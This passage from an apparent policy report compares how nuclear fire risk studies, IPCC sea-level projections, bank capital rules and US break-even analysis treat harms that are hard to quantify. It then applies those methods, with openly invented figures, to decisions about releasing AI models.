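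Sabotage was more clearly left out because it was hard to quantify. The team said that no method existed for estimating how often saboteurs would succeed, and argued that the consequences could not exceed those of the worst accident already in the study. That would limit the harm from a successful attack, but without an estimate of frequency, the study's total risk still included nothing for sabotage.

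### Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and the final version, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks where cables entered the reactor building. The flame ignited the sealing material and then the cables. Firefighters took almost seven hours to put the fire out, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, and it affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems for one reactor and most of those for another (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*).

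About five and a half hours into the fire, the operators of the first reactor lost control of the valves that kept its pressure low. Only one small pump could still add water, and it could not have kept up for long. Workers repaired the valve controls in just under four hours, and the reactor shut down safely. A year earlier, inspectors had recorded that the plant's cabling fell short of good industry practice, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, but nobody had corrected the problem.

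Reactor designers rely on backups, but a fire can disable several at once. If each of two pumps has a 1-in-100 chance of being out of action, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. Adding a 1-in-1,000 chance that a fire has burned through the cables to both pumps raises this to about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from fire.

### The first estimate

The Environmental Protection Agency cited Browns Ferry in its comments on the draft. The study team replied with a calculation based on what else would have had to go wrong, given the fire, for the core to melt during the most dangerous period.

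| What would have had to fail | Chance |
|---|---|
| Restarting a steam-driven cooling pump within two hours | 0.4 |
| Opening a bypass to roughly double the flow from the working pump | 0.3 |
| Restoring power to a set of standby pumps | 0.4 |
| Controlling the pressure with the relief valves | 0.06 |

Multiplying these gives 0.0029, or roughly 1 in 300. American reactors had run for about 200 years in total and had suffered one such fire, so the team divided by 200 to get 1.4 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They rounded this to 1 in 100,000 and described it as about 20 percent of the risk from all other causes. The unrounded figure is 29 percent of that risk.

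The team also tried assuming that three of the four repairs took 50% longer. The chance of a core melt from fire then rose to 5 in 100,000, as high as the chance from all other causes in the study combined. The team still concluded that fire did not affect the validity of its overall result.

A review group appointed by the NRC was "unconvinced" that fires contributed negligibly to the risk (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group objected in particular to the figure for the relief valves. The study had treated the moment of failure as random, but the last four valves had stopped working because their shared tank ran out of compressed air. The group pointed out that the same mathematics would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

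Later analysts estimated a 0.03 to 0.40 chance that the fire would have melted the core, roughly 10 to 120 times the original figure. Dividing 0.20 by 200, as before, gives 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, twenty times the study's total for all other causes. One fire is a poor basis for a frequency, and plants have changed a great deal since. Still, the team used this method to argue that fire hardly mattered, when they could easily have used it to show that fire was a bigger risk than all other causes combined.

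### Rules before estimates

In 1980, before this argument was settled, the NRC added Appendix R, a set of fire protection rules much more specific than the general criterion in place since February 1971. Operators had to separate backup cables and equipment by at least 20 feet of clear space, or protect them with fire barriers and active fire protection, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

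Appendix R requires an operator to assume that a fire breaks out in a given part of the plant and to show that one way of shutting down the reactor would survive it. Because the fire is treated as certain, the operator doesn't need to forecast how often fires start. This worked fairly well. The NRC (1999) cites a study in which the changes cut the estimated chance of core damage by a factor of 3 to 10 at the plants examined, although fire could still account for an important part of the remaining risk.

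Estimates of fire risk came later, after the NRC asked every operator in 1991 to examine its own plant's vulnerability to fire, earthquakes and other hazards that the earlier plant studies had left out. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, compiled the fire results and found that about a third of plants had a higher estimated chance of core damage from fire than from internal causes such as pump failures and broken pipes. In 2004 the NRC let operators replace the fixed rules with a programme based partly on estimated risk.

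An estimate of this kind starts with a list of possible fires. For each, the analyst multiplies the number of ignitions expected per year, the chance that the fire spreads far enough to destroy important equipment before someone puts it out, and the chance that losing that equipment leads to core damage. The sum over all the fires is the plant's annual risk. An invented plant with three possible fires might look like this:

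| Fire | Ignitions per year | Destroys vital equipment | Core damage follows | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical cabinet below the main cables | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Oil in the turbine hall | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 in 100,000 |
| Rubbish in a storeroom | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 in 100,000 |

The storeroom burns fifty times as often as the cabinet but contributes a twentieth as much risk. In a real study, most of the work is finding out which cables run above which cabinet. Analysts begin with cautious guesses and refine them only for fires that still look important, so the figures for minor fires are often too high.

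The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) estimated that fire had a 2 in 100,000 chance per year of causing core damage at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Reactor Safety Study had also used as a model. The estimate for internal causes was 0.45 in 100,000, so fire made up about 82 percent of the total, excluding earthquakes.

### Are the fire estimates too high?

The newer estimates also give fire a large share. Siu, Coyne and colleagues, in *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, a paper by NRC staff, report that 20 reactors whose operators applied for the risk-based option averaged 4 in 100,000 per year from fire, about 70 percent of their total risk. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the NRC's name for this method.)

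Industry engineers argue that such figures come from multiplying cautious assumptions together. An analyst who doubles the ignition frequency, the chance of spread and the chance of core damage overstates the risk eightfold. The engineers also observe that the models predict many more dangerous fires than plants have had.

Siu and colleagues found that last point compelling, and their comparison supports it. Three recent plant models predicted roughly 0.1 reactor shutdowns from fire per year, but the recorded rate was about 0.03. The models predicted about 0.01 fires per year that cut off outside power, compared with a recorded rate of 0.002. All three also ranked yard fires, such as burning transformers, first or second in importance, though none of the 50 reported between 1985 and 2012 had come close to damaging a core.

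The industry's case has weaknesses too. Its engineers had discounted older fires because they believed fires were becoming rarer, but later data disproved this. The models also omit some dangers, including several fires at once, as happened at the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 2010. *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (Nowlen, 2001) had already listed multiple fires and smoke that hampers firefighters among the things that fire studies handled badly.

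Siu and colleagues tried to settle the matter by estimating the risk from actual fires, but the result depended on whether they included the Browns Ferry fire. Their estimate was slightly higher than the models' with that fire and much lower without it. They thought the lower estimate was probably closer to the truth because plants had changed so much. They concluded that the models may well overestimate the risk, by an amount they could not state with confidence.

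Even if the fire estimate is much too high, that would not justify counting the risk as zero again. If the risk from fire is 4 in 100,000 and makes up 70 percent of the total, the other risks add up to about 1.7 in 100,000. Fire would still account for 44 percent of the total if its estimate were cut to a third, and 19 percent if it were cut to a tenth. An exaggerated estimate can still do harm by drawing money towards fire and away from other problems, such as worn-out pumps. But engineers can debate and test each factor in the estimate, which they could not do when the 1974 draft gave no figure for fire.

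### Fifty-nine centimetres

Ice sheets raise sea levels mainly when their surfaces melt and when their glaciers slide into the ocean and break up. By the early 2000s scientists could model the melting reasonably well, but some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had begun to move faster than the models could explain.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for the world's governments, projected in *The Physical Science Basis* (2007) that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999, across six emissions scenarios. The heading above the figures read "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The projections included ice flow at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003, but no large acceleration.

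The IPCC knew of the process but left most of it out because it was hard to quantify, and told readers that "a basis in published literature is lacking". It added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that it could not exclude larger values. It declined to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

Many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper bound anyway. The IPCC's previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so the new range looked like good news. A Wall Street Journal editorial in February 2007, citing figures from a draft, said the panel had halved its high estimate. But the central estimates had barely changed. The ranges were narrower mainly because the panel had better information about the parts of sea-level rise it could model, and partly because it treated uncertainty differently.

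By November the IPCC evidently thought its warning needed to be stronger. Its *Synthesis Report* (2007) kept the same range but said that the upper values were "not to be considered upper bounds for sea level rise".

Coastal planners read the caveat more carefully than the newspapers did. In 2009 the Australian state of New South Wales told its planners to allow for 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. A government technical note adds 59 centimetres from the IPCC's range, 20 for faster ice flow and 14 for regional differences, then rounds the total of 93 down to 90. Without the allowance for ice flow the total would have been 73, so including it changed the decision. But the benchmark included only the part of the caveat that came with a number, and nothing for the "larger values" that the IPCC could not exclude.

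### Adding the ice

The strongest argument for change was that the ice sheets were losing ice much faster than before. The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that Greenland lost about 34 billion tonnes of ice a year in 1992–2001 and 215 billion a year in 2002–2011, while Antarctica's annual loss rose from about 30 billion tonnes to 147 billion. Their combined contribution to sea-level rise grew from less than a fifth of a millimetre a year to about a millimetre a year.

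Critics pressed the panel at the same time. In 2007 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in the journal Science that the IPCC's search for consensus had led it to play down uncertainties that its models did not capture. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer, projected sea-level rise without using ice models. He worked out how fast the sea had risen at past temperatures and extended the relationship forward, which gave much higher projections. Both men had worked on chapters of the 2007 assessment, but not on its sea-level figures.

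In its 2013 report, the panel did not adopt Rahmstorf's method. It had low confidence in such projections, which could be about twice as high as those of physical models. Instead it added an estimate of rapid ice flow based on research published since 2007. For Antarctica, this was between −1 and 16 centimetres by 2081–2100. The panel did not know enough to say how warming would alter this range, so it used the same one for every emissions scenario, which was crude but much better than leaving rapid ice flow out.

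| IPCC report | Rise under the highest emissions | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26–59 cm by the 2090s | Spread of model results, without rapid changes in ice flow |
| 2013 | 52–98 cm by 2100 | "Likely" range, with ice flow |
| 2019 | 61–110 cm by 2100 | "Likely" range, with more ice loss from Antarctica |
| 2021 | 63–101 cm by 2100 | "Likely" range |
| 2021, low-likelihood case | Approaching 2 m by 2100 | Possible collapse of unstable ice |

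The rows are not strictly comparable, because the scenarios and starting dates differ. The 2013 report also applied its new methods to a middle scenario from 2007, which allows a fairer comparison. For that scenario, the range for the end of the century rose from 21–48 centimetres to 37–69. Better estimates for glaciers account for some of the increase, and ice flow accounts for much of the rest.

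"Likely" means a chance of at least two in three, so the sea could quite possibly rise above the range. In 2013 the panel gave this possibility one sentence, saying that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might add several tenths of a metre. In 2021 it showed the possibility on the main chart as a separate dashed line. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland. As the edge retreats it reaches thicker ice, which flows out faster, and tall ice cliffs may also break under their own weight. The panel had low confidence in any figure for these processes, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 or 5 metres by 2150 under very high emissions.

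This line has no probability, so nobody can use it to calculate an average. But an engineer designing a flood barrier can check whether the barrier could be raised later if the sea rose by 2 metres, and a town choosing a hospital site can build higher up the hill.

### An accident and a slow accumulation of evidence

Both corrections took about the same time. The NRC adopted Appendix R five years after the Browns Ferry fire, and the IPCC included rapid ice flow in its range six years after leaving it out. But the two bodies corrected their omissions in very different ways. The fire happened on a known date in a plant that the NRC licensed, and the commission could order every operator to move cables before anyone had a good estimate of the risk. The IPCC can only assess research that others have published, so it had to wait for measurements and models, and no single event showed the public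 that the 2007 range was too low.

The accident was also lucky, since nobody died and the core survived. If the candle had gone out, operators might have gone on for years using cables that inspectors already knew were badly arranged. Ice-sheet researchers didn't need a disaster to correct their omission, but they relied on satellites that could measure the ice's mass and governments willing to pay for them.

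### Why the warning did not travel with the number

The IPCC's honesty is hard to fault. The panel stated the exclusion directly above the figures, explained it in the text and gave a partial correction. Inventing an upper bound would have been worse than giving none.

A range looks like an admission of uncertainty. Someone who reads "18 to 59 centimetres" will probably assume that the scientists have allowed for what they don't know, and that 59 is what happens if things go badly. Journalists and planners who copy the two numbers into another document rarely copy the heading too. Even if a caveat such as "larger values cannot be excluded" remains, it doesn't indicate whether to add 5 centimetres or 5 metres.

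The Reactor Safety Study had run into the same difficulty. It acknowledged only in an appendix that its fire calculation applied just to Browns Ferry and that a more general model was needed. Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, did not emphasise the uncertainties enough and had "lent itself to misuse" in arguments about reactor safety. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

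Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are lacking, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding)". The exception for bounding is important. New South Wales acted on the 20 centimetres because it was a number, however rough, and the IPCC's 2-metre line gives planners a rough figure for the part that the 2007 report described only in words. Where even a bound is impossible, analysts can at least make clear that the published figure is incomplete. "At least 59 centimetres in the worst scenario, plus any faster ice flow" is clumsy but much harder to mistake for a maximum.

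AI developers face the same choice when they publish a verdict on a model. When Google deems a model's risk "acceptable" because the model reaches no threshold, readers will repeat that word more often than they mention the framework's limited scope. The sentence that gives the verdict could also list the harms Google did not assess.

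## Bank capital charges and break-even analysis

Bank supervisors and American regulators have each found a way to let poorly measured harms affect a decision, whereas listing unassessed harms beside a verdict would only warn readers. Supervisors make banks hold capital against risks that the banks' models miss. Regulators work out how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to reverse a decision, then judge whether it could plausibly be that large.

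### Risks not in VaR

Banks that trade bonds, currencies and derivatives must hold capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Many have calculated how much they need from value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. VaR models rely on past price movements, so they work badly for assets that rarely trade. A price that nobody has updated for weeks looks stable in the data, which makes the asset seem safe.

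The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2013) sets out the British supervisor's remedy, the "risks not in VaR" framework:

1. At least every quarter, the bank lists the risks that its model misses or captures poorly. The supervisor can add to the list.
2. Where there are enough data, the bank calculates a separate VaR for each risk, both for normal times and for a period of market stress.
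3. Where VaR is unsuitable, the bank runs a stress test, which estimates the loss in a severe but specific scenario. It must hold capital at least equal to that loss.
4. The bank adds up the charges without assuming that a gain on one risk will offset a loss on another.

For example, if the bank could lose £4 million from one missing risk and £3 million from another, it holds £7 million against them, even if it thinks the two losses would never happen together.

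A bank also has a reason to be honest about its list. Its capital requirement can rise if its losses exceed VaR too often, but it can ask the supervisor to disregard a loss from a risk that it had already declared and held capital against. An update the supervisor published in December 2023 replaces the framework with a similar one called "risks not in models", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendix* (2023).

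### The Basel charge for thin data

The Basel Committee writes banking standards that national authorities turn into law. Its newer rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, and require banks to test whether each risk factor has enough data to go into the model. A risk factor is a market rate or price that affects the value of a bank's holdings, such as the extra interest investors demand from one company.

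The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* accepts only "real" prices as evidence. These come from actual trades or from committed quotes, at which a dealer is obliged to buy or sell. A bank's own valuation does not count. The factor passes if it has real prices on at least 24 days in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. It also passes if it has them on at least 100 days, however they are spread. Three invented factors show how this works:

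| Days with a real price | When they occurred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Two each month | Pass |
| 60 | All between January and June | Fail |
| 100 | All between January and June | Pass |

The last result is odd because nobody has seen a price for six months. The supervisor can correct it by deciding that the data are unsuitable, which makes the factor "non-modellable" again.

For each non-modellable factor, the bank devises a stress scenario at least as cautious as its main model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires the loss to be set at a 97.5 percent confidence level for a period of market stress, assuming the bank needs at least 20 days to exit the position. The European Commission offers two methods for setting the scenario. One uses past movements in the factor directly and is allowed only when there are enough observations. If the supervisor rejects the bank's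 scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss.

Unlike the British rule, the Basel formula assumes that most of these losses will only partly coincide:

charge = √[(0.6 × sum of losses)² + 0.64 × sum of squared losses]

Two losses of $10 million therefore produce a charge of about $16.5 million instead of $20 million.

The charge gives the bank a reason to look for data. Suppose a factor requires $10 million of capital as non-modellable but would add only $4 million inside the main model, where other holdings partly offset it. Passing the test frees $6 million. If capital costs the bank 10 percent a year, it can spend anything less than $600,000 a year on the data and still save money. It could buy records of other firms' trades from a vendor whose data have passed an audit.

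The bank could also split the factor in two. For example, a company's rarely traded bond may move mostly with a bond index that trades every day. The bank can then model the index and pay the special charge only on the difference between the bond and the index.

### Banks' objections and the rules in 2026

Banks have long argued that the charges overstate the risk. In *Identification and capitalisation of non-modellable risk factors*, Montoro, Becker and Popken called the requirements conservative and proposed a more "risk-adequate" way to add them up. The data test can also be criticised for counting trades rather than measuring risk, since a bond may trade rarely because its owners are content to keep it.

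Banks can avoid the charge by giving up their own models and using the standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formulas. The Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), both did so, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). They still hold capital against their trading risks, but the charge no longer gives them a reason to gather data.

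Although the Basel text carries an effective date of January 2023, large jurisdictions were still changing their versions in 2026. In April, Britain was reviewing American and European proposals before finalising its rules on internal models (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). The EU planned permanent changes to keep up with softer American rules. The temporary relief it granted in June did little to encourage banks to use their own models, according to Bautzer (2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). In November, Wilkes (2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*) reported that risk managers expected only a small increase in the use of internal models even after the permanent reform.

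The EU reform was still unfinished in early December. The Commission was likely to drop a planned rebate for banks on the standardised approach, while dealers wanted more credit for holding different kinds of assets (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). The incentive to gather data is sound in principle, but little evidence so far suggests that it outweighs the cost of running a model.

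### Break-even analysis in US regulation

American agencies usually compare the costs and benefits of a major rule in dollars, but some effects have no accepted dollar value. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) notes that weighing such effects may ultimately be a value judgment by the president and his appointees. Break-even analysis narrows that judgment to whether the unmeasured benefits are large enough to justify the rule. If a rule's measured costs exceed its measured benefits by $100 million, its unmeasured benefits must be worth at least $100 million.

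Sunstein (2024) describes a rule to improve drivers' view behind their cars, which the Department of Transportation adopted partly because of benefits it could not quantify. Many of the people at risk were very young children, and in some cases the driver was the child's own parent. The $9 million that agencies usually assign to preventing one death, called the "value of a statistical life", might therefore be too low. Suppose the rule's costs exceeded its quantified benefits by $100 million and it would prevent 50 deaths (both numbers are invented). The unquantified benefits would then need to be worth another $2 million per death prevented. People can disagree about whether that amount is reasonable, but it is easier to discuss than whether sparing parents' anguish is worth $100 million.

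The official guidance on these analyses is Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The current version dates from September 2003. OMB issued a new version in November 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025, according to Susan Dudley of George Washington University, after an executive order earlier that year required OMB to reinstate the 2003 version. The 2003 version recommends break-even analysis, under the name "threshold" analysis, when unquantified effects are likely to matter, but does not make the result binding. The economist Kenkel had criticised the 2023 draft, partly for departing from standard practice on effects without a dollar value.

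A recent dispute shows what break-even analysis could add. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended its decades-old practice of putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier figures had given the public a "false sense of precision". A spokesperson said that not monetizing a health effect did not mean ignoring it (Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026)).

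Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for years. They point out that the agency gave only six lines to uncertainty about costs, which it still counted in dollars. Hubbell has a stake in the method because he once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, but the criticism that the agency treated costs and benefits unequally is easy to check and seems right.

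The EPA made the change in its assessment of a gas turbine rule. The rule would cost industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. At $9 million per death, it would pay for itself if it prevented about five deaths every two years, even with no other benefits. An official can consider whether that is plausible without claiming to know how many deaths the rule would prevent. The EPA's worry about false precision is a reason to publish a range or a break-even value rather than costs alone.

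### An AI release with invented numbers

The same method works for a decision to release an AI model. Let *B* be the net measured benefit, *N* the number of users and *h* the average unmeasured harm per user, all over the same period. The release does more good than harm if *B* − *Nh* is above zero, so the break-even harm is

*h*\* = *B*/*N*

Suppose a release brings a net measured benefit of $50 million and 10 million people use the model. An unmeasured harm averaging $5 per user would cancel that benefit. The company then has to judge whether $5 is plausible. An average is hard to judge, so it helps to ask how badly a smaller group would have to suffer to cancel the same benefit.

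| Share of users harmed | Number of people | Break-even harm to each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000,000 | $5 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $500,000 |

At $9 million per death, six deaths would be enough. If the unmeasured harm is emotional reliance, the company could use the 1-in-1,000 row to ask whether that many users might lose a job, a relationship or months of good health because of the chatbot. Clinicians and surveys could help answer this, but neither could supply a precise value for *h*.

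If the plausible range for *h* includes $5, the company cannot decide whether to release the model by break-even analysis alone, but it can use the analysis to estimate the value of better evidence. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be $2 or $12. The average is $7, so releasing the model would do $20 million more harm than good on average, and the company should hold it back. If a study revealed the true value, the company could release the model when *h* is $2, for a gain of $30 million. There is a 50% chance of that result, so the study is worth up to $15 million.

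A company that counts the blank as zero would see a gain of $50 million and have no reason to pay for the study. If a regulator imposed something like the bank charge, requiring the company to enter $12 until it had better evidence, the company would calculate a loss of $70 million and want the study done quickly.

### Who sets the number

Under EU law, banks develop their own extreme scenarios "to the satisfaction of their competent authorities" (Better Regulation, *Article 325bk Calculation of stress scenario risk measure*, 2019). This division of work makes sense because the bank knows its holdings best but also has the most to gain from a low figure. The threat of having to use the maximum possible loss discourages it from submitting a weak scenario.

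An AI developer that set its own figure could put the harm at $4.90 per user. An outside body would need the power to reject that figure, and California's law gives no one that power. The EU's AI Office is a more likely candidate, since it already receives developers' reasons for accepting a risk. But the Basel fallback would not transfer well. A bank that owns a bond can lose no more than the bond is worth, whereas nobody can state the maximum loss from an advanced AI model, so a regulator that required that figure could block every release.

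Break-even analysis needs less authority, because anyone who knows *B* and *N* can calculate the threshold and argue about it. Companies often publish the number of users but seldom publish an estimate of the net benefit. *B* also has to include benefits and costs to other people, but a company might be tempted to enter its own profit instead.

### Stopping invented harms

A supervisor can impose capital charges only for things a bank holds, which limits how many invented risks can be counted. AI developers have no comparable inventory, so a critic could name 20 speculative harms and put each at $1 per user, for a total of $20. The Basel formula would reduce this only to about $12.50, still far above the $5 threshold. An assessment therefore needs a rule for which harms to include as well as a rule for adding them up.

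A reasonable entry test would require a documented case or an experiment showing that the harm can happen. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule worked for Astra partly because the doubt came from strong results on relevant tests. Someone would still have to set the standard of evidence, and a strict one would exclude new harms for a while.

Smaller penalties also limit the damage from mistakes. A capital charge makes a position more expensive but doesn't forbid it, and the bank can reduce the charge by finding data. A developer could similarly start with 100,000 users instead of 10 million. At $12 of harm per user, the total would be $1.2 million instead of $120 million, and the developer would learn something about the true figure. A limited release does much less to contain a harm that a single user could cause, such as a biological attack.

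### Harms without a price

Capital charges suit banks because their losses are financial and shareholders can absorb them. An AI company could set aside $50 million for people its product injures, but that would not bring back a dead child or restore a profession's lost skills. For such harms, the useful part of the banking rule is the requirement to list what the risk model omits and make unfavourable assumptions about those omissions until there is evidence. Instead of holding more capital, the company would have to delay the release, make it smaller or monitor it more closely.

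Break-even analysis is more flexible, because its threshold need not be in dollars. An employer could ask how many unfair rejections would outweigh the time saved by an automated hiring tool. The answer requires an explicit value judgment, and people who think no number of unfair rejections is acceptable will reject the question. The average harm per user also doesn't show who is harmed. A $5 annoyance for each of 10 million users has the same average dollar cost as five or six deaths among them, but few people would treat the two as equivalent.

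Even a threshold in other units may be of little use for a gradual loss of human influence, which nobody can trace to one model. An analyst could calculate how much of the total loss one release would have to cause to cancel its benefits, but could not tell whether it causes that much.
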